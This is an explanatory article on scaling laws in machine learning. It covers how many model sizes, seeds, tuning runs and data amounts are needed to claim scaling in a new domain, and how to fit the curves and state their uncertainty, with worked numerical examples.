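# How much evidence is needed to claim scaling behavior in a new domain

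## What it means to claim that a model scales

A scaling law is a formula that gives the error of a machine-learning model as a function of its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers estimate one by training models of increasing size and fitting a curve to the results. They often extend the curve to models that nobody has built. The best-known laws describe language models, and researchers have since announced laws for time series, proteins, single cells and robots, sometimes based on only a few training runs.

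How much evidence a scaling law needs depends on how strong the claim is. A few model sizes can show that larger models did better within the range tested, and with careful work they can support a forecast somewhat beyond that range, but they cannot support a long extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters, after an extensive search for good training settings. The law held for a model of 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. When curves fitted to separate samples of runs were extended further, they diverged, because each sample gave a very different estimate of where improvement would stop. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how far a law can be projected. Among the papers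 that reported the number of data points behind each fit, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was mostly under 50.

### What grows and what falls

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count, N, is the usual measure of the model's size. Training data, D, is the set of examples the model learns from, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) for language, time points for forecasting, and demonstrations for robots. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token for the transformer, the network design behind most language models, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Because any two of these quantities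 determine the third, a claim that a model "scales" is incomplete unless it specifies which of them grew and what happened to the others.

Loss is the error that training reduces. For a scaling law, researchers measure it on data not used in training. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. In forecasting, the loss may be the squared difference between the predicted and observed values.

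A task metric measures performance on the task users care about, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly or a robot's success rate. It often improves as loss falls, but Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide what seem to be qualitative changes in ability.

### The power law with a floor

Most claims about size rest on one formula:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)

L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters. E is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. Some of it comes from chance in the data. For example, no model of a fair coin can get its cross-entropy below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Mislabelled examples can add to E. The second term, A·N^(−α), is the part of the loss that increasing model size can reduce. A sets the scale of this term, but its value means little by itself because it depends on the units of measurement. The exponent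 α sets how fast the term shrinks. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the term by 10^(−α).

Suppose first that E is zero. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α·log N, a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot loss against size on log-log axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by equal factors. With α = 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 21%, so halving the loss takes about a thousand times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to language models and found an exponent of 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

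If E is above zero, the logarithm of L no longer splits into two simple terms. The excess loss, L − E, still plots as a straight line, but the plot of L itself bends and flattens towards the floor. Its slope at any point is −α·(1 − E/L), which approaches zero as L approaches E. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues got straight lines for images and video only after subtracting a floor estimated from the same runs. For language they plotted the full loss, because even the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of a floor.

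Two invented curves show what is at stake. Both start from a loss of 4.00 at 10 million parameters.

| Parameters | No floor, α = 0.1 | Floor of 1.5, α = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 million | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| 1 billion | 2.52 | 2.64 |
| 10 billion | 2.00 | 2.27 |
| 100 billion | 1.59 | 2.02 |
| 1 trillion | 1.26 | 1.85 |

At 100 million parameters, the two curves differ in loss by only 0.01. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the seed, the random starting point of a training run, moved the loss of their own models by roughly 0.02, so we could not distinguish these curves using models only up to that size. At a trillion parameters, one curve predicts a loss almost 50% higher than the other. On the second curve, successive tenfold increases in parameters cut the loss by 20%, 17%, 14%, 11% and 8%, even though the exponent stays the same.

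The floor also makes exponents from different papers hard to compare. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula with a second term for data, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They found E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their α is more than four times Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, but with unlimited data, the slope of their curve on log-log axes is only about 0.06 at one billion parameters, because the floor, E, makes up most of the loss there.

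If a team varies only model size and holds the data at 20 billion tokens, the data term B/D^β stays fixed at about 0.54 and adds to E. By Hoffmann's formula, the loss would then level off near 2.23 rather than 1.69, and the team could mistake a shortage of data for the limit of what any model can learn.

### Where the idea came from

Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, dates the modern study of scaling laws to work at the Chinese company Baidu by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They cut training sets into portions that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each portion, and repeated this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, where earlier theory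 had led them to expect 0.5 or 1. They also sketched a curve with three regions: with very little data models do no better than guessing, then comes the power law, and finally the curve flattens at an error that more data cannot remove. Kaplan and colleagues extended the idea to parameters and compute in language models, over six orders of magnitude in model size, and according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) they gave the phenomenon its name. (Hoffmann and colleagues later disputed their advice on how to divide compute between size and data.)

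Kaplan and colleagues thought it natural to conjecture that such relations would hold for other kinds of data, but admitted they had no solid theory of when to trust them. Researchers in other fields had a practical reason to look for scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues had already presented their curves as a way to estimate how much data and compute a target accuracy would require. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2023), called scaling laws "a powerful tool for driving investment", because they let a team propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence in the result. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the 2025 essay *Three Observations* that spending brings "continuous and predictable gains". A biology or robotics group with its own scaling law can make the same case to its funders.

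The word "law" makes the case for scaling sound stronger than it is. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out that physical laws have centuries of precise experiments behind them, whereas a scaling exponent can change with how researchers prepare the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

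### Five levels of claim

Claims about scaling come in five levels, and each needs different evidence. An announcement may have a level 5 claim in its headline but experiments that support only a level 2 claim. A hypothetical team that trains models to forecast river heights can illustrate the levels.

At level 1, the claim is that larger models did better, for example that a model with 100 million parameters had a lower loss than one with 10 million. Two runs are enough to make the claim, but not to rule out luck. The claim is refuted if the order reverses when both runs are repeated with new seeds, or if retuning the smaller model closes the gap. Retuning matters because Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), so careless tuning tends to exaggerate the benefit of size.

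A level 2 claim is that loss follows a smooth trend within the range tested, for example, "Across six sizes from 1 million to 300 million parameters, loss fell steadily at every step." It doesn't cover sizes outside that range. Two sizes are not enough to show a trend, because a straight line passes through any two points. Another model inside the range would refute the claim if its loss differed from the trend by more than the noise between seeds. Kaplan and colleagues found a deviation of this kind in their compute curve, which had a conspicuous lump where the best networks went from one layer to two. They left the one-layer networks out of the fit and said so, which is fair practice, but the resulting trend covers only networks with at least two layers.

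A level 3 claim is that a specific law fits, such as "Over our ladder, loss equals 0.8 + 12·N^(−0.25)." The team is now claiming a formula and its fitted values, which should be reported with their uncertainty. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) makes this kind of claim, with a power law fitted to five model sizes. Its general formula includes a floor, but the fitted one has a single term and no floor, so the choice between the two columns of the table above was made before the fit. A pattern in the errors, such as the largest models all falling above the curve, is evidence against a level 3 claim. If another formula fits equally well, the trend still holds, but there is no longer a reason to prefer this particular law. Lavie and colleagues note that the power-law form itself may be an artifact of fits that allowed too few alternatives.

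At level 4, the law has correctly predicted the loss of larger runs. For example, a paper might report, "We fitted the law to models of up to 100 million parameters, it predicted a loss of 0.87 for one billion, and we then trained that model and measured 0.87." The test needs a held-out run larger than every run in the fit. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) made this distinction early, observing that previous studies had shown that power laws exist but had not offered a way to predict the performance of a given model.

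The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success at level 4. OpenAI fitted a law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the large run began and without using its partial results, closely matched the final loss. A good fit does not guarantee accurate extrapolation. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula fitted the full set of data from Hoffmann's own experiments well. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute to the largest held-out runs, its predictions got worse. A held-out run refutes a level 4 claim when its loss misses the prediction by more than a margin set beforehand. An accurate prediction supports the law only over the distance tested, so success at ten times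 the size of the ladder is weak evidence about a thousand times.

Level 5 is the claim that the law predicts abilities, for example "With ten billion parameters, our model will warn of floods three days ahead as reliably as the national service does." This usually requires two relations to hold, one from scale to loss and another from loss to the task metric, and the second can fail even when the first holds. A model that reached its predicted loss but missed the promised flood warnings would refute the claim. Some forecasts of this kind do work. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of the rate at which models solve a benchmark's problems, provided the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With only smaller models in the fit, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became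 unreliable. Such successes are far from general even for language models, the field with the most data. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

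## Choosing and training the runs

Any claim stronger than "the larger model did better" needs a ladder, a set of models of increasing size trained in the same way. The ladder's span is the ratio of its largest size to its smallest. Before training, a team has to decide how many sizes to include, how wide the span should be, how many times to repeat each run, how thoroughly to tune each size and how much data to give it. A poor decision can make the plotted trend curved, steeper or noisier in ways that look like effects of scale, and better curve fitting afterwards rarely corrects this.

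### The number of sizes and the span

The power law with a floor has three unknowns (E, A and α), so it can fit almost any three points that fall and level off. You need at least four sizes to detect a misfit. A law with a separate term for data has five unknowns and needs even more runs.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, looked for the minimum evidence needed in practice. They gathered the training records of 485 published language models from more than 40 families, each with a shared design, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In the main tests, they used a family's smaller models to predict the loss of its largest. They called five models "a safe bet" and found that adding more, even small ones, made the predictions steadier. The best predictions were typically off by about 4%, compared with an average error of 18% from assuming that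 the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one.

Language modellers can sometimes train models of only one size by borrowing the size exponent from an earlier model family. Choshen and colleagues used this shortcut in the OLMo family to predict a model with 7 billion parameters from one with 1 billion, with an error below 1%. For the OPT family, the error was 15% to 37%. The shortcut isn't available in a new domain, which has no earlier families to borrow from.

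Adding a larger model to the ladder usually improved the forecast. However, one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had an outlying loss, and including it could make the forecast worse even though it was closer in size to the target. Cross-validation, which refits the law with some models left out, did not reveal such outliers. Their influence shrank only as the ladder gained more models.

A wide span makes this kind of bad luck less harmful. Suppose a team fits a straight line to five sizes, evenly spaced on the log scale, and the largest model's loss is 3.5% too high. The fitted exponent drops by about 0.012 if the span is 10, which matters when the exponent is near 0.1, but by only 0.004 if the span is 1,000. A short span also hides the bend towards a floor, as with the two invented curves in the previous section, so the plot looks straighter than it should.

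Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many nearby ones. Adding smaller models to a ladder takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so by their count one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. But small models cannot fully replace large ones. When Li and colleagues refitted their own data without the models above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best balance between model size and data shifted substantially. Most of the 51 papers in their survey trained only models below a billion parameters, and 13 went beyond two billion.

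The models should differ in size and as little else as possible. Lourie and colleagues increased the depth and width of their networks together, from 2 layers to 16 and from a width of 64 to 1,024. A team that adds layers at one step and width at the next may see a kink in the scaling curve where the design changed and mistake it for an effect of scale.

### Seeds

Choshen and colleagues cite differences in loss of up to 3.5% between runs that differ only in their seed, whereas Kaplan's estimate of this variation, 0.02, is less than 1% of the loss. Because these estimates are so far apart, a team in a new domain has to measure its own noise. Seed noise scatters points on either side of the trend, and with one run per size, nobody can tell whether a point is off the trend because of its seed or because of a real change in scaling.

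The team can spend its budget on repeating runs at each size or on adding sizes. Choshen and colleagues recommend adding sizes, because every new model adds a new seed and new information about scale. That is good advice for fitting the curve, but without repeats the team can't measure the noise directly, because the scatter around the fitted curve mixes noise with any error in the formula. Repeating the smallest size and one of the larger ones a few times is a reasonable compromise, and it would also show whether the noise changes with size.

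*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, goes further by training every model five times and evaluating the average of the five predictions. This makes the curve less noisy, but the law then describes an ensemble of five models. An ensemble usually has a lower loss than its average member, so such a law should not be compared directly with one fitted to single runs.

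### Tuning at each size

Lourie and colleagues tested directly how much tuning a ladder needs. They trained transformers of seven sizes on English web text. They used the four smallest (4 to 34 million parameters) for the fit, the next two (67 and 134 million) for validation, which guided their decisions during the research, and the largest (268 million) for testing. At each size they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of data in each step. They tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest.

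They then fitted the law again using only part of the search. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise and extrapolated weakly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

The reason is that good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of cross-entropy) of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all fail to get that close to the best loss about 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% of the time at the larger one. With 64 tries, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.5% even at the smaller size.

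As models grow, the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter also falls towards one. After M tries, the expected gap to the best loss is proportional to 1/M if two matter and to 1/M² if only one does. In a worked example that ignores seed noise, Lourie and colleagues calculate that 14 tries with one such hyperparameter do as well as 100 with two or 858 with three.

Poor tuning can make the fitted line too steep or too flat. Running the same brief search at every size leaves the small models too high on the plot, which makes the line too steep. If a team instead tunes the small models well and copies their settings unchanged to the large ones, the large models may sit too high, which flattens the curve. The team may then report a floor that more careful tuning would have removed.

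Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of size and data, instead of following the best run at each size, halved the squared error on the test model. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut that error by 98%. A rough law was already visible without this change, but not with only four configurations.

A team with a fixed budget can divide its search unevenly across model sizes. Lourie and colleagues consider four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest. If the law is a straight line on the log-log plot, an error in the largest model's log loss shifts the forecast by its full amount, errors at the first and third sizes count half, and an error at the second has no effect. Their solution is to do many runs at the smallest sizes but use most of the compute on the largest. They derived this scheme but left testing it to future work.

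These results all come from one kind of text and mostly one network design. Moving the network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, to an older position made tuning harder at every size. At 134 million parameters, many configurations still clustered around a worse loss. Researchers in a new domain therefore cannot assume that their larger models will be easy to tune.

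### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Few teams have the compute for hundreds of runs at the largest model sizes, so they tune hyperparameters on small models and apply them to larger ones, which is called hyperparameter transfer. This takes some care because the best values change with model size. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate was 0.004 for a model with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for one with a billion.

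One method rescales the network's starting values and learning rates so that the best setting stays roughly constant as the network grows. Another finds the best values at several small sizes, fits a trend to them and extends it. Toto 2.0, a family of forecasting models, used this kind of transfer. Lourie and colleagues report that many such methods work reasonably well, and suggest this is because large models are less sensitive to these settings. One check that takes relatively little compute is to train one of the larger models at half and at double the transferred learning rate. If either gives a clearly lower loss, the transfer has failed and the losses measured for the largest models are too high.

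Li and colleagues recommend using a fixed learning rate or a set formula, which seems to conflict with this emphasis on tuning. They found that searching for the best rate at each model size made their fits less stable than using a fixed rate. They suggest that a coarse search adds noise because it leaves each model at a different distance from its true optimum, but they lacked the resources to test this. The results with 4 and 16 configurations fit that explanation. Li and colleagues also judged their fits by stability and similarity to published laws, not by predictions for larger models. On this evidence, a thorough search is best, a tested transfer rule is a reasonable substitute, and a coarse search at every size is likely to be worse than either.

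### Whether data grows with the model

The remaining choice is how much data to train each model on. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law to language models that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. Its predictions for nine combinations, given in the table, show why this choice matters.

| Parameters | 200 million tokens | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.33 | 4.41 | 3.92 |
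| 100 million | 4.41 | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| 1 billion | 3.99 | 3.07 | 2.58 |

A team with a small dataset may train every model on all of it, which corresponds to reading down the first column. The advantage is that only size changes. But the fixed data term adds to the floor, as in the earlier example, and here raises it to 3.64. The first tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 17% and the second by only 10%, so the team could conclude that its domain has no scaling law, even though size lowers the loss by the same amount in all three columns. Making several passes over the same data adds another complication, since Li and colleagues note that repeated data produces different scaling patterns.

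Growing size and data together avoids this problem. Along the diagonal, where every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the loss falls from 5.33 to 3.49 to 2.58. But the team can no longer tell how much of the fall came from size and how much from data. A formula in which only data matters, 1.69 + 3.64·(D/200 million)^(−0.306), matches all three losses to within 0.01, and so does the equivalent formula in which only size matters. For a 10-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the data-only formula predicts a loss of 2.58, the size-only formula predicts 5.33, and Hoffmann's law predicts 3.92.

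*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. When data is a fixed multiple of model size, the size and data terms change together, and only the difference between their exponents distinguishes them. That difference is usually small (0.34 against 0.28 in Hoffmann's law). Halving this difference makes the fit about four times more ill-conditioned, so small errors in the losses can more easily cause large errors in the fitted numbers.

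The researchers also devised a test of whether a design separates the two effects well, and applied it to 24 published designs. Thirteen failed, most by a modest margin. In those cases the split between size and data is weakly determined, but the fit is not useless. Training at a single ratio is still adequate for a team that only wants to forecast larger models at that ratio, because the combined effect is well determined.

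A size-by-data grid solves both problems. The team trains each size on several amounts of data, as in the table. Each column then shows the effect of size and each row the effect of data, and a column that flattens early indicates a data shortage. One study of single-cell models used this design. In experiments with about 1,900 small language models, Kricheli and colleagues found that designs that varied size and data independently gave better predictions of held-out runs than designs with fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. Their models had at most 77 million parameters and learned only from English text, so the size of the advantage may differ for larger models or other data, though the algebra behind it does not depend on language.

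The grid has to cover a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. When Li and colleagues refitted a law using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, its predicted optimum for large budgets was below 18. When they used only runs with at least 22, the predicted optimum was above 22. A team that samples ratios on only one side of the true optimum may therefore get an estimate that errs toward that side.

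A grid takes less compute than it seems. Suppose the team modelling river heights trains five model sizes (1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million parameters) on 20 million, 200 million and 2 billion time points. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, all fifteen runs together take only 1.6 times as much compute as the largest one. Trying 256 configurations of the smallest model on the smallest dataset would add less than 2% to the total.

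Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can further reduce the compute needed for the grid, because one run then supplies losses at several amounts of data. Many researchers avoided them because the learning rate usually follows a schedule set for the full run, so a model stopped halfway differs from one trained on a schedule of that length. Choshen and colleagues found that including checkpoints still substantially improved accuracy, provided they dropped the earliest ones. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, errors exceeded 15% with all checkpoints and fell to between 4% and 10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens. Li and colleagues, however, found the benefit unreliable.

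Lourie and colleagues used a cleaner method. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, saved eight checkpoints, and briefly trained each one further while lowering the rate to almost zero. This gave eight properly finished models per configuration, but they share a seed and most of their training, so they add little information about noise.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

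The best-known dispute over scaling laws was about how to divide compute between size and data, and several of the choices above help explain it. With Hoffmann's formula and a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, the point where a small percentage increase in size reduces the loss as much as the same percentage increase in data. The best size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). If α = β, size and data should grow at the same rate.

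In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than training data as compute increases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their result as the best model size growing as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With a hundred times the compute, a team would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times the data. Developers followed this advice, and Lourie and colleagues say that this left GPT-3 and other early large models under-trained. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times the compute would mean ten times the parameters and ten times the data. They attributed the difference to their larger models, later checkpoints, different learning-rate schedule and varied amounts of training data.

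Later work traced the gap to more mundane causes, especially among the small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced both results by changing a few decisions. According to Lourie and colleagues, these were which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately for each scale. Li and colleagues also list lowering the learning rate at the end of training, though Choshen and colleagues cite the same work as casting doubt on its importance. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), likewise pointed to how parameters were counted and to the small scale of the experiments.

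Which parameters are counted matters because language models have large tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and these tables hold most of a small model's parameters. In Lourie's ladder, the output table alone accounts for about 93% of the counted parameters in the smallest model, but only 19% in the largest. Leaving it out would increase the ladder's span from about 80-fold to more than 900-fold and change the slope of the line.

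Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable scaling law from each. They concluded that the definition makes little difference once tuning is thorough. But Li and colleagues found that leaving out the embedding tables changed the fitted laws substantially, and that the gap widened at large scales. Both results may hold, because several definitions can each give a smooth curve that predicts larger models measured in the same way, even if the curves have different exponents and so imply different ways to divide compute. Teams should therefore state how they count parameters and use the same definition throughout.

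Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter may not hold outside language either. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports a data exponent larger than the size exponent for every way of writing molecules it tested. By the formula above, the best model size then grows faster than the data, as Kaplan had recommended for text. The best ratio for a new domain has to be measured with a grid of runs in that domain.

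### What papers leave out

Readers often cannot check any of these choices. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce it. Forty described the training setup, 36 defined the variables in their equations, and 29 described how they evaluated their models. Twenty-eight described the curve fitting, 19 released their analysis code, and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute.

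In response, Li and colleagues propose a checklist in four parts:

- **The law itself:** its form, its variables, the numbers to fit, and the assumptions behind it.
- **Training:** how many models, of which sizes, on how much data and which data, and whether any data repeats; how the team counts parameters and compute; how it chooses hyperparameters and the network's shape, and whether these change with scale.
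- **Data collection:** which checkpoints enter the fit, which metric the team uses and on which dataset, and whether it smooths or otherwise alters the scores.
- **Fitting:** the method and its starting values, any points left out, and how the team tests the finished law.

The checklist has no separate question about repeated seeds or the number of configurations tried at each size. A paper claiming a scaling law in a new domain should also report both, because they can change the curve substantially.

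## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

Once the runs are finished, a team fits a formula to the sizes and losses. Two teams can fit the same formula to the same losses and get different exponents, and the error margin either publishes may be far too small.

### The usual procedure

Most researchers follow the method that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They first measure how far a candidate curve is from each run by computing the log residual r, which is the natural logarithm of the predicted loss minus that of the observed loss. An r of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high.

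The residuals must then be combined into one number. Least squares adds up r², which gives a single bad run a lot of influence. The Huber loss, which here measures the curve's misfit rather than a model's error, adds r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) when it is larger. Beyond δ, the penalty grows linearly with |r| rather than with its square. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001. At that setting, a run that is 3.5% off the curve adds 3.6 times as much to the total as a run that is 1% off, compared with about 12 times under least squares. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) sets δ to 0.05, which amounts to least squares for all but the worst runs.

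No formula gives the best values of E, A, B, α and β, so an optimiser starts from a guess and adjusts it until the fitting error stops falling. The usual choice is L-BFGS, which uses its recent steps to estimate how the error surface curves. It can settle on values that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

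The fitted law depends on the optimizer's starting points. Li and colleagues refitted a reconstruction of Hoffmann's data and got almost exactly the published law when they started from the published values, but a full grid of starting points found a curve with a lower misfit. On their own models, the full grid often gave the law furthest from Hoffmann's, which suggests that the misfit has many local minima. Replacing the Huber loss with squared or absolute error changed the results less, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

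Many papers fit a straight line to the logarithms. Li and colleagues advise against this because taking logarithms changes the weight of each error, though this makes little difference in a typical ladder, where the largest loss is less than twice the smallest. The bigger problem is that a straight line leaves out the loss floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this omission can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its true value.

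### A ladder worked in full

Suppose a team trains models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 million parameters and measures losses of 3.000, 2.660, 2.435 and 2.287. These losses follow the law L = 2 + x^(−0.3) without noise, where x is the number of parameters in millions. The team doesn't know the law, so it fits a straight line on log-log axes by least squares and gets L = 2.956·x^(−0.065).

| Parameters | True loss | Straight line |
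|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.000 | 2.956 |
| 4 million | 2.660 | 2.701 |
| 16 million | 2.435 | 2.468 |
| 64 million | 2.287 | 2.255 |
| 1 billion | 2.126 | 1.886 |
| 64 billion | 2.036 | 1.439 |

Within the ladder, the line misses each loss by about 1.5%, and its R², the share of the variation in log loss that it explains, is 0.98. A high R² is weak evidence for a power law without a floor, because any smooth, steadily falling curve is close to some straight line over a short range.

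The line fails quickly outside the ladder. By about 405 million parameters, six times the size of the largest model, it drops below 2, a loss that no model can beat. It predicts a loss of 1.44 at 64 billion parameters, where the true law gives 2.04. The fitted exponent is 0.065, less than a quarter of the true 0.3.

The residuals do suggest that the real curve bends, since the true losses lie above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. The slope between neighbouring sizes also falls, from 0.087 to 0.064 to 0.045. But with four points and seed noise of 1% or more, a team could easily attribute this pattern to chance.

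### The standard error of an exponent

Suppose now that a straight line really is the right law and that the only problem is noise. The standard error of the slope, roughly the typical distance between the fitted exponent and the true one, is

σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the natural logarithm of each model's size, x̄ is the average of x, and σ is the noise in log loss. For the four sizes above, the logarithms are 0, 1.39, 2.77 and 4.16, and average 2.08. Their squared distances from the average add up to 9.61, and the square root of that is 3.10. With 1% noise, the standard error is 0.01/3.10, or 0.0032.

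If the team knew the noise in advance, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either way. Usually the team has to estimate the noise from the scatter of the same four points around the line. Estimating the line's slope and intercept leaves only two degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 4.30. The margin is then ±0.014, about a fifth of an exponent of 0.065.

The formula shows which extra runs are worth most. All the ladders in this table have 1% noise.

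| Ladder | Standard error | 95% margin, noise estimated from the fit | 95% margin, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sizes, 1 to 64 million | 0.0032 | ±0.0139 | ±0.0063 |
| The same, plus 8 million | 0.0032 | ±0.0103 | ±0.0063 |
| 7 sizes, 1 to 64 million | 0.0027 | ±0.0070 | ±0.0053 |
| 4 sizes, 1 million to 4.1 billion | 0.0016 | ±0.0069 | ±0.0032 |

A model with 8 million parameters is exactly at the centre of the team's range of sizes on the log scale, so it doesn't help estimate the slope. It only improves the estimate of the noise, which repeated seeds can also do. Adding three sizes within the original range cuts the slope's standard error by 15%, while spreading four sizes over twice the range on the log scale halves it. Once the team has measured its noise, it is therefore better to use runs to widen the range.

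An error in the exponent affects a forecast more the further it extends beyond the fitted sizes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the uncertainty increases with the logarithm of that distance. For the four sizes up to 64 million, with the noise estimated from the fit, the forecast at 64 billion has a 95% margin of about 13% either way, even though the straight line is correct in this example.

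### What the floor adds

A team that suspects a floor has to estimate E along with A and α. With the same four sizes and 1% noise, this raises the standard error of the exponent to about 0.084, 26 times that of the straight-line fit, because a higher floor with a steeper exponent gives nearly the same losses over a short span. In the table below, the second and third laws stay within 1% of the first at every size in the ladder.

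| Parameters | 2 + x^(−0.3) | 1.75 + 1.235·x^(−0.205) | 2.15 + 0.86·x^(−0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.000 | 2.985 | 3.010 |
| 4 million | 2.660 | 2.679 | 2.637 |
| 16 million | 2.435 | 2.450 | 2.426 |
| 64 million | 2.287 | 2.277 | 2.306 |
| 64 billion | 2.036 | 1.878 | 2.159 |

The largest of these exponents is twice the smallest. With 1% noise, four runs cannot reliably tell the team which law is right.

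A team can calculate a margin for the forecast itself. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) does this by calculating how much the forecast changes when each fitted number changes slightly. It combines these sensitivities with the covariances of the fitted numbers, which measure how uncertain the numbers are and how their errors are correlated. The multiplier again depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of points minus the number of fitted numbers.

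For the four-size ladder with noise known to be 1%, this method gives a 95% interval of about 1.81 to 2.27 for the loss at 64 billion parameters. Applied to the straight line, which wrongly leaves out the floor, it gives a narrower interval of 1.36 to 1.52 that misses the true loss of 2.04. A confidence interval is calculated as if the formula were correct and measures only the effect of noise, so a team that leaves out the floor will look more certain than one that treats it as unknown.

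If the team also has to estimate its noise from the four points, fitting three parameters leaves one degree of freedom. The multiplier is then 12.7 and the margin is about ±1.5, which is too wide for a useful forecast.

### Bootstrap intervals

Most scaling papers that report uncertainty use the bootstrap, which estimates it by refitting the curve to altered copies of the data. In the standard version, a team with 50 runs draws 50 of them at random, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The team fits the scaling law to this sample and repeats the process hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the fitted exponents is the uncertainty interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* draws 200 samples and fits each from scratch, with at least eight starting points per sample so that a poor search for the best fit does not distort the spread of exponents.

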